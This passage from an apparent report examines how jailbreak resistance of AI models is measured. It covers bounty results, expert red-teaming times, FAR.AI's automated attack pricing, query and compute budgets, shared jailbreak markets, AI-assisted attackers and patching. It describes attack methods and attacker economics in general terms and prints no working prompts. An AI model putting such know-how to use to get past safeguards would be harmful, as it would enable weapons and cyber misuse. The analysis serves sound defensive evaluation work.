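The derivation gives every tester the same *p*, but real testers vary widely. This would matter less if a developer could draw testers at random from everyone who will attack the system. The rule of three would then still give an upper bound on the average success rate, even if a handful of people accounted for all the successes. But testers have to hear about a programme, apply, pass the screening and think the reward is worth their time, and the best jailbreakers may not do all of these.

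Suppose 50 of 10,000 attackers are experts who always succeed, and the rest never do. If the experts don't take part in the testing programme, a test with 183 ordinary testers will find nothing, and so will one with 18,300. By the rule of three, the larger test would seem to show that fewer than two attackers in 10,000 could succeed, although all 50 experts could.

Recruiting more testers doesn't solve this problem unless some of them belong to the tier in question. A developer making a claim about experts should count only the experts among its testers. If ten of the 183 had been experts, *n* would be ten. The approximation is poor for such small numbers, but solving the original equation gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, so ten failures by experts would be compatible with a system that one expert in four can break.

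The third system in the table above is a real one, and testers in its bounty programme made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclosed that expert red-teamers outside the programme had found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result may have been accurate about the people who took part, but it would have been false as a claim about expert attackers.

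Claude Fable 5 is a second example. According to XOOMAR, writing on the programmers' site DEV Community, Anthropic said an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreaks before the launch. Yet AISI broke the model within hours or days, depending on the task. SecurityWeek reported another alleged jailbreak soon after the launch, and Anthropic disputed it.

### Expert hours at the UK institute

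AISI has a small team of specialists try to break a system and reports how long they take. This measures how much work it takes someone who can probably break the system, rather than what share of people can.

AISI's best-known comparison covers two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, both tested with requests related to biological misuse. AISI needed ten minutes of an expert's time to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first model. The second took more than seven hours and required developing a new universal jailbreak. The times therefore measure different kinds of work. A beginner who had read about the public weakness might have broken the first model nearly as fast as the expert, but AISI expected a novice to take far longer than seven hours on the second.

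The hours vary with the type of harm and the company, as well as the date. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, reported about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and there are several reasons to agree. Each figure comes from one team, so we can't tell whether another would have taken two hours or 20. The figures also leave out the two years of earlier tests that gave the team its experience and methods. RAND distinguishes between total and marginal cost, and seven hours is the marginal cost for specialists who have already broken many models. Someone starting from nothing would have to learn the skills first.

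Inside help can shorten the time further. When AISI tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal policies on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored the conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards and enforcement so they could examine individual parts. Few outside attackers would have any of this, so the hours the testers needed are a cautious estimate for outsiders and perhaps a fair one for an attacker with an accomplice in the company.

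Later results don't simply continue the rise from ten minutes to seven hours. AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, took up to six hours. Safeguards may still have been improving, because Davies said that AISI's attacks had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. If attacks and safeguards improve at the same rate, the time required stays the same, even though an attacker using last year's methods would find the new system much harder to jailbreak. To separate the two effects, AISI would have to try its old methods on new models, or its new methods on old ones.

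### Recent system cards

Developers publish a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports jailbreak testing by four private red-teaming organisations, which used both people and automated methods. OpenAI told them which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated its severity by how much of the model's ability remained.

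OpenAI's account does not give the number of testers or their hours. If each organisation counts as one trial, *n* is four and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. Four failures are therefore consistent with half of all such organisations being able to break the system. The case for Astra is stronger than this if the four worked for months with large teams, and weaker if each spent a week.

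The omission matters because the hours that skilled people spent would be direct evidence of how hard universal jailbreaks are to find. OpenAI accepts that some probably exist for any model of this type, and says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find them. The card does include an estimate of 200,000 GPU hours for part of OpenAI's automated search. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000.

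Those automated searches, which had inside access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. The four organisations' lack of qualifying finds therefore doesn't show that Astra's safeguards held throughout testing.

### What a bounty reveals

Without published hours, the size of a bounty may look like a measure of difficulty. Anthropic's top reward in 2025 was $26,000, or $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. That is more than most security professionals earn, which suggests that the programme should attract good people.

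However, only someone certain to succeed can count on $520 an hour. Suppose 339 people each worked for 50 hours and four of them won $26,000 each. Together they would earn $104,000 for 16,950 hours of work, or about $6 an hour. A specialist with an even chance of success could expect $260 an hour. A bounty therefore appeals most to people who are confident in their skill or who enjoy the work anyway.

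Anthropic paid testers $95,000 in the invited campaign, including almost $3,000 for completing surveys. The remaining $92,000 or so was all for partial successes, as nobody earned the full reward. Spread over 4,720 hours, it comes to about $20 an hour.

An unclaimed bounty shows only that nobody both had a qualifying jailbreak and was willing to hand it over for the reward. Somebody may have found one and kept it for private use, or sold it to a buyer who offered more. Others may never have looked. A claimed bounty is more informative because it shows that one person was willing to find a jailbreak and hand it over for no more than the reward and perhaps some reputation.

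Even that differs from what an attacker would pay. Someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic for $26,000 may refuse to sell it to a terrorist at any price, or may demand far more because of the legal risk. A skilled attacker could spend 50 evenings on the work and almost no money. Automated search gives a more direct dollar estimate because a tester can add up the computing costs.

A developer can estimate whether its reward is high enough to recruit from the tier it wants to test. An expert who normally earns $150 an hour and expects a 20% chance of success after 50 hours would give up $7,500 in earnings, so the reward would have to be at least $37,500 to make the attempt worthwhile. That is more than the $35,000 maximum in Anthropic's later campaigns. If most experts are in that position, the developer will have to pay them by the hour, whether or not they find anything.

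## Testing with automated attacks and estimating a price

Human testers are slow and expensive, and it is hard to work out afterward how many hours they spent. Software can send far more prompts, and the model developer's bill shows what they cost. In July 2026, FAR.AI used this approach to estimate the cost of jailbreaking four leading models.

### How FAR.AI ran its test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It accessed all four through the developers' own services, so the test included any classifiers around the models.

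The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. When the researchers simply asked, Grok had answered 15 of the 360 requests after ten tries at each, Gemini and GPT had each answered one, and Claude had answered none.

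The researchers then collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers fixed all 1,500 in advance, making them static attacks rather than adaptive ones, which change in response to how the target reacts.

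Running every combination on every request and model would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so the researchers applied a three-stage filter separately to each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%), which makes it a universal jailbreak |

The first stage took 240,000 prompts. These are the numbers of combinations that passed all three stages in at least one domain:

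| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Even the two weaker models had no universal jailbreaks in biology. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore misleading when it says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical results support that price only for a method that works in at least one domain. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gives a plausible reason why biology was better protected. Developers began with biological safeguards, and safeguards take about a year of work to make ready for use.

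### How often the graders were wrong

Three automated graders, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer. One judged whether the answer complied, one whether it addressed the request, and one how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three.

To check the graders, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers themselves, then reviewed every disagreement without knowing who had given which verdict. The graders' verdicts matched the final labels 89% of the time. They counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

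Missed successes matter a good deal when the threshold is 75%. If a combination works on 90% of requests, graders with these error rates would record a success rate of about 69% (0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%), and the combination wouldn't count as universal. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a combination that always worked would score only about 67% on average.

The lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But the calculation assumes that the graders are equally likely to miss any success, whereas an effective method probably draws fuller answers that are easier to recognise. The graders did pass ten biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Both services also blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before the model could answer, which is separate evidence of stronger safeguards for biology.

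The labelled answers included 100 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of these 200 was a real jailbreak. This is reassuring about those models, but without any real jailbreaks among their answers, nobody can estimate how many successes the graders would miss on a well-defended model. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

### The price formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who buys access to the model and works through the combinations in random order until one proves reliable. The expected price is:

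cost per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

- The cost per attempt depends on the length of the prompt and answer and on what the developer charges.

- The attacker first tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Survivors get 95 more tests, for a total of 103. If a share *s* of the combinations survives, the average is 8 + 95*s* attempts. A test of 103 requests is just long enough to distinguish a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger. (FAR.AI's own last stage used 72 requests.)

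- The number of combinations tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass. If 20 out of 1,000 would pass, the attacker tries 50 on average. Combinations near the threshold count as fractions, since they might pass or fail.

- The last term raises the price if the successful combinations are mostly variations on one idea.

For example, the researchers put Grok's price for cyberattacks at $206 for an attacker who screens combinations this way, and at $954 for one who runs all 103 tests on each. If the screen rarely discards a good combination, the screening attacker makes an average of 103 × 206/954, or about 22, attempts per combination, so about 15% of combinations survive the screen.

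The other terms in this table are assumptions chosen to match the published total. But five cents per attempt is realistic, since Grok's random search cost about $3,650 in total for at least 40,000 prompts, or at most about nine cents each.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.05 | Assumed |
| Attempts per combination | 22.2 | Worked out from the two published prices |
| Combinations tried | 37 | Assumed |
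| Correction for near-duplicates | 5 | Assumed |
| Expected price | $206 | Published |

Without the correction, the price in this example would be $41. The researchers argue that ten variations on one technique are really one weakness, so a model with ten unrelated weaknesses should be cheaper to break. This is questionable for the attacker they describe, who picks combinations at random. That attacker is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated methods, because only the share of combinations that work matters. The correction is a better guide to how easily the developer could fix the problem, since one repair might stop all ten near-copies.

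### The average price and the price of the first success

The $58 in FAR.AI's announcement is an average, the amount the researchers spent on the random search against Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks they found. For cyberattacks alone the average was $24, far below the $206 in the example. The averages for single domains can be lower than the overall average because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts once in each of their averages, three times in total, but only once in the overall average.

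An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the expected cost of finding the first is the more relevant figure. The gap between $24 and $206 must come largely from the correction for near-duplicates and the stricter test of reliability, because stopping at the first success doesn't change the average number of tests per success. If 63 of 1,000 combinations work, FAR.AI tested about 16 for each success, and someone who tries them in random order also finds the first after about 16 on average.

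An attacker can succeed after spending less than either figure. If each combination has the same chance of working, someone with $100 to spend has nearly a 40% chance of finding a jailbreak whose expected cost is $206.

The screening method also affects the price. Without a screen, Grok's median price across the five domains rises from $164 to $925, and Gemini's from $393 to $3,300. The models ranked in the same order in every variation the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

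### What the $14,200 limit measures

The price table covers four models in five domains. Twelve of its 20 entries are "more than $14,200". These are all ten entries for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the biology entries for the other two models.

None of the tested combinations worked in these cases, and dividing by zero successes would give an infinite price. The researchers therefore replace the number of successes with three, following the rule of three. The result is a censored estimate, or lower bound:

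cost per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tested ÷ 3

The bound is proportional to the number of combinations tested. For the same models, it would have been $142,000 if FAR.AI had tested ten times as many combinations without success, and $1,420 if it had tested a tenth as many. The bound also depends on the chosen confidence level, and falls to about $9,200 at 99% confidence instead of 95%.

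Two terms, the cost per attempt and the share of combinations that survive the screen, should still depend on the model. But the figure is the same for models from four companies, and whether or not the attacker screens. This suggests that the researchers used one price for all the models and included the cost of all 103 attempts on every combination.

If so, the implied price is 28 cents per attempt for a pool of 1,500 combinations, or 41 cents for the 1,000 random ones. Grok cost at most nine cents per attempt, so the biology bound for Grok would be under $5,000 at its own prices. Screening would reduce the bounds further. If no combination survives the first eight requests, the attacker doesn't pay for the other 95, and the $14,200 bound falls to about $1,100.

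The bound therefore depends mostly on how much testing FAR.AI did and what it assumed about the attacker. A better result to quote than the price is that none of the 1,500 combinations worked, because this is evidence about the model. It is weaker evidence than 1,500 independent trials would give, since all the combinations use the same 23 core techniques. In the extreme case where only the core technique matters, there were 23 trials, and up to 12% of similar techniques could work.

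The bound is also on the average cost. If the true success rate were exactly at the limit, about one attacker in ten would succeed by the time they had spent a tenth of that average.

FAR.AI's "more than a hundredfold" difference between models depends partly on the same bound. In the price table, $14,200 is 69 to 139 times Grok's price, depending on the domain. The real difference could be much larger, since the strongest models may have no jailbreak of this type at any price.

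### An attacker with somebody else's tools

FAR.AI calls its attacker "low-effort", which is fair if the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, including the adapted techniques, the software that combines them, the test requests and the graders. The published prices are what RAND calls marginal costs. They exclude the cost of obtaining these tools, although FAR.AI notes that many of the techniques take only about 15 minutes to find online. They also exclude the attacker's time and any accounts lost to bans.

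The prices for Grok and Gemini, from $102 to $581 outside biology, are within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest attacker tier, OC1. FAR.AI's minimum price for Claude Fable 5, $14,200, exceeds the $10,000 budget of OC2, but this doesn't show that the model withstands OC2 attackers, who work for several weeks and can change tactics when something fails. AISI needed only hours to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges. Ten hours of a specialist's time at $150 an hour would cost $1,500, about a ninth of $14,200. Cognitive Revolution gives a longer estimate from Gleave, that a determined expert would need weeks to break the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both estimates are for a different attacker from the one FAR.AI priced.

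Even without adaptation, the expert's 500 combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. They were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the successful random combinations worked in only one. The expert left out techniques that seldom help and consistently used the effective ones. Both sets did best against the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than found new ones.

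This was one person's judgement, and the expert didn't tailor the combinations to a particular model or revise them after seeing the answers. Readers may assume otherwise from FAR.AI's phrase "hands-on expert steering". The 500 failures against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of what the same expert could do in a week of trying and adjusting.

FAR.AI also used the test to define its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably produces harmful help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that other developers' publicly described defences already stop, so failing the standard shows that a developer has neglected available protections. Meeting it doesn't show that a model is secure.

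The standard is useful for ruling out models that almost anyone with the tools could break. A developer that meets it can claim resistance to attackers who recombine public techniques, but not yet to attackers who adapt. Open-weight models are outside the comparison for now. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading one.

### What static tests miss

Two other recent benchmarks concentrate on known techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful prompts and analysed the results of 11 kinds of attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. Artificial Analysis tests whether models still refuse when attacked with common techniques, and plans to add more sophisticated ones.

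An average over attacks, like the 18.7%, can make a system look safer than it is, because a misuser will keep using whichever of the 11 attacks works best. For example, more than 98% of FAR.AI's random combinations failed to become universal jailbreaks on Gemini, but the remaining 18 were enough for an attacker.

Three of the larger systems in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have detected the attacks and refused, or failed to process the altered prompts correctly. Maple and colleagues also found that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, the opposite of the main error in FAR.AI's test. The success rates from the two tests therefore wouldn't be comparable even if the attacks and models had been the same.

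Static tests have a more serious weakness when developers know the attacks in advance. A developer can train a classifier on published techniques until it stops all of them, but the next attacker will try something else. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who attacked 12 recent defences whose developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed to counter each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

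Other defences with good static results may not fail so badly. The 12 were research defences, and they may have lacked equivalents for most of the layers around a commercial model, such as account monitoring. But the result is a good reason not to infer that adaptive attacks would be difficult just because no static attack worked.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, and repeating that search across so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where static attacks stop making progress. The static test is therefore least informative about the two models that passed it. It would be sensible to run the cheap static test on every model, then spend the budget for adaptive attacks on the models with no failures.

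### Counting computation

A price in dollars changes whenever a developer changes what it charges. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of the target model, any second model that writes the prompts, and the judge. They estimate the operations for one reply as 2 × the model's parameter count × the number of tokens. For each attack, they plot the success rate against the computation used so far and read off how much computation the attack needs to succeed on half the requests.

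The study tested ten small open-weight models with three kinds of attack: fixed templates, prompts that a second model rewrites after each failure, and a method that uses the target's internal calculations. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fixed templates needed 23 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, and the method that uses internal calculations needed 400 trillion.

Attacks with similar success rates can require different amounts of computation. With ten tries per request, fixed templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% to the largest, but reaching a 50% success rate took almost three times as much computation on the largest. Some of that increase comes from the larger model using more computation for every reply, rather than from better safeguards. On a hosted service, the developer's computers do that work, not the attacker's.

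Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the attacker's budget and the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a version of Qwen3 that had extra safety training with the original. When a second model rewrote the prompts, the original was more robust at small budgets and the safety-trained version was more robust at larger ones. Against the method that uses the model's internal calculations, the safety-trained version did worse at every budget, complying with 67% of requests compared with 36% for the original. A developer who published only the template results (83% for the safety-trained version and 86% for the original) could have reported a small improvement.

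Even the most demanding attack took only one to three minutes on a single graphics processor per request. The method is therefore more useful for comparing attacks on small models than for showing that any attack is too expensive for a misuser.

Counting operations also gives the wrong answer for copied attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a ready-made jailbreak from the internet counts as zero computation, but plays this down because developers are likely to patch public jailbreaks in newer models. They often do, but a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next.

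### Giving every attack the same number of queries

An outsider testing a closed model can count queries but not operations. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 11 published attacks up to 100 queries to the target per harmful request, counting refused and blocked queries. They chose to limit queries because every attack on a hosted model needs them, and usage limits and account bans make them scarce.

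The best attack depended on the budget. These are the success rates of two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model:

| Attack | 5 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| A second model searches for better prompts | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Random variations of the prompt | 43.5% | 96.0% |

The search ranked first after five queries and second after 100, so a paper's ranking would have depended on where it stopped. Across five models, the random variations averaged 81% with 100 queries, better than six of the seven attacks that use a second model. A set of eight fixed templates averaged 91%. Complicated attacks had often looked better in earlier papers partly because they had larger budgets.

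The ranking also depended on the target. With 20 queries, one attack succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5 and 12% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while another succeeded on 31% and 54%. A tester who uses only one attack may therefore rank two models incorrectly. The fixed templates, which worked on 76% and 86% of requests to two open-weight models in this comparison, worked on only 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

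A real difference between two models can be harder to see when attackers have a larger budget. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once 69% of the time against Neon and 25% against Astra. With 200 attempts, the figures would be almost 100% and 94%. Calling Astra "four times as robust" would therefore be roughly true for a single attempt but nearly meaningless if the attacker makes 200.

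Counting queries to the target leaves out other resources an attack uses. The attack that needed the fewest queries, about four on average, made many more calls to the model that wrote its prompts. He and colleagues recorded those calls separately, but their budget doesn't cover the length of the prompts, the developer's charges or the time people spent writing templates. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) measured tokens per query, which is closer to what a customer pays for, and found that some attacks used far fewer tokens than others with competitive success rates.

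A developer can use the number of queries to estimate how much account bans would add to the dollar price of an attack. In the example for Grok, the attacker tries 37 combinations with about 22 requests each, or roughly 820 requests before the correction for near-duplicates. If the developer banned an account after every 50 requests, the attacker would need 17 accounts. According to Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks bans are weak at present because resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit for each account. If the attacker lost a $20 deposit with each ban, the deposits would total $340, more than the $206 that FAR.AI estimated for the whole attack.

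## How shared jailbreaks, AI assistance and patches change the result

The result of a jailbreak test applies to one version of a system, on the dates of the test, against attackers who start without a working method. Even if the system stays the same, the result can come to overstate its resistance if somebody publishes a jailbreak or attackers get better AI assistants. It can also understate the system's resistance once the developer patches the weakness the testers found.

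### What a copied jailbreak costs

Suppose an expert who charges $150 an hour takes 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, at a cost of $7,500, and posts it online. Each later user spends 20 minutes finding it and trying it out, which costs them $10 if their time is worth $30 an hour.

| People who have used it | Total cost | Average per person | Cost to the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $10 |
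| 10 | $7,590 | $759 | $10 |
| 100 | $8,490 | $85 | $10 |
| 1,000 | $17,490 | $17 | $10 |

The average cost matters mainly if the finder sells the method instead of posting it. With 25 buyers, the expert would break even at $300 each, less than a third of the budget of RAND's lowest attacker tier, OC1.

Publishing a jailbreak sometimes saves later users much less work than this. The methods that won Anthropic's public challenge still needed hours of extra work for a new question. A developer can measure the savings by giving a successful method to a novice tester and timing how long the tester takes to get answers to new questions.

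### Forums, markets and private methods

In 2023, anyone could find jailbreaks for the leading chatbots. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. People uploaded universal jailbreaks, which the site vetted briefly. Users then voted on which ones worked, so a beginner could start with the highest-ranked.

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or the chat platform Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later, according to *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks in circulation. A developer who watched only websites would have seen them late. Later in 2023, people began to offer models packaged with a jailbreak as a service, so customers no longer had to handle the jailbreak themselves. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their methods in public, to avoid detection.

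There is much less public evidence about paid markets. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for them, but this shows only that it takes the possibility seriously. Attackers can also share methods inside a closed group, where people monitoring forums would not see them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models.

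Some people who look for jailbreaks legitimately keep private collections of them. 0DIN, a company that pays for jailbreak reports, said it already held 11 ways around Claude Fable 5's safeguards when another one made headlines in June 2026. A count of published methods would not have included them. However, 0DIN has a commercial reason to publicise that number, and the bypasses may not all be universal jailbreaks.

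An attacker might also save a good jailbreak for a more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when this would pay. Suppose the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and AI capabilities double every *τ* months. Suppose also that using the jailbreak today is worth 1 unit to the attacker, and that each doubling adds another unit. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

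2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

The first term falls as the jailbreak ages, and the second rises as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or about 1.44*h* − *τ*. If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

The essay takes *τ* as roughly 4.3 months, based on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. With that value, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. METR's newer figure of 3.6 months, from November 2026, lowers this threshold to two and a half months. With a half-life of six months, the attacker should wait 4.4 months, but this raises the expected value by only 22% compared with using the jailbreak immediately. Many attackers wouldn't delay a project for that. Waiting makes more sense for attackers who expect their methods to last for years, as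 unknown software flaws often do. The essay cites an estimate that such flaws survive for a median of about five years.

The main argument against worrying about private jailbreaks is that attackers have to use them to benefit, and each use may expose the method. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of noticing the method in each conversation. A single attacker who needs 40 conversations has a 45% chance of finishing undetected (0.98⁴⁰). If ten attackers share the method and have 400 conversations between them, the chance that the developer never notices it falls to 0.03%.

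Sharing a jailbreak means others can use it with less effort, but it probably also shortens the time it works. That is reassuring about methods posted on public forums, provided that the developer looks for them and can block them, but less so about a single careful attacker who needs only a few answers.

### Is a novice with an AI assistant still a novice?

Some attackers can ask a model to develop a jailbreak instead of finding an existing one. How well this works depends on both the attacking model and the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs drawn from 27 models. They first removed the safety training from the attacking models so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacking model had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using two established methods that imitate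 human persuasion.

Stronger models were better attackers and harder targets. Success fell slowly as the target's ability approached that of the strongest attacker, then rapidly once the target was ahead. The researchers measured ability by the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores *a* and the target *t*, the gap between them is

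*δ* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*))

For the median target, the predicted attack success rate *S* satisfies

ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)) = 1.5*δ* − 0.7

These are the success rates the formula gives for some illustrative scores:

| Attacker's score | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 11% | 4% |
| 80% | 33% | 13% |
| 90% | 63% | 33% |

If a novice replaces an assistant that scores 62% with one that scores 90%, the predicted success rate against the 80% target rises from 11% to 63%, even though the target and the novice's own skill stay the same. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out.

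The formula describes a trend, and safety training can matter more than general ability. Three early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers, so the researchers left them out of the fit. The researchers also predicted that human red-teamers would become less effective as models overtook them. They represented a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which is a crude substitute for jailbreak skill because people can learn a trick on one request and apply it to another. In 2026, AISI's specialists were still breaking leading models within hours or days.

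Open-weight models are an obvious choice for a misuser's assistant because nobody can ban the user or monitor the work. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If general ability follows a similar pattern, a new closed model is more capable than the assistants most misusers can run freely, but it may be less capable than the latest of them after a year in service.

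Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, give more direct evidence about what a novice could do. They instructed four widely available models to jailbreak nine others in ten-turn conversations, without further human help. The overall success rate was 97.14%, but a request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a response with the most harmful rating. This happened for 68 of the 70 harmful requests. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers together succeeded on only two requests. Success also depended on the attacking model. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on 13% and sometimes revealed its plan.

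Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that non-experts can now jailbreak models cheaply, which is plausible for the weaker targets. However, the researchers wrote the attacking models' instructions, and the attacking models mostly used strategies from those instructions. Some of the jailbreak skill therefore came from the researchers, though a novice could copy their instructions as easily as a finished jailbreak.

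In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed and improved new attack algorithms without a human in the loop. The researchers tested the algorithms against an open-weight safeguard model, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of requests that the agents had not used during development, while more than 30 existing methods reached at most 50%. These attacks require access to the target's internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model don't have. But in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

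OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares human red-teamers with a model OpenAI trained to carry out prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material such as emails or web pages to redirect an AI agent. The model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Prompt injection is a different problem from getting a model to help with a weapon, so we can infer little about misuse jailbreaks from the 84%. But the result shows that an AI attacker can outperform experienced people at a related task.

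Novices can't use GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, because OpenAI keeps it internal. They would also struggle to build an equivalent, because training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Developers with better automated attackers can therefore find and fix weaknesses before most misusers reach them, so AI assistance doesn't always favour the attacker.

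"Novice" still usefully describes domain skill, at least for laboratory work, but it no longer implies low jailbreak skill. An AI assistant can supply that skill, and it can keep trying for as long as the user pays for computing. A claim about novices should state which assistants they may use and how much they can spend on them. A test of that claim would give an unskilled person the best available open-weight model with its safety training removed. If the testers had only a chat window and no assistant, the claim would cover only novices who work without one.

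### What patches do to a 50-hour jailbreak

A developer may learn of a jailbreak from its own monitoring, a bounty report or a public forum. It can ban the accounts involved, which stops those users for a while, or patch the safeguards, which should stop everyone who relies on the same method. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that attacks revealing a fundamental weakness could require new defences that take weeks or months to develop.

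Anthropic tested the quick kind of fix on about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming, split into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write variations on the earlier prompts and trained a classifier on them. The jailbreak success rate on the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier could add days. The share of harmless questions blocked also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

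This is good evidence that a patch can stop close relatives of a known jailbreak. But the people who wrote the later prompts weren't responding to the new classifier, as real attackers would be.

To see how much patching speed matters, suppose a misuser needs help every day of an eight-week project. Finding each jailbreak takes an expert 50 hours at $150 an hour, and other people publish a new one every 30 days.

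| | Each jailbreak survives 5 days | Each jailbreak survives 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks needed for eight weeks | 12 | 1 |
| Search time | 600 hours | 50 hours |
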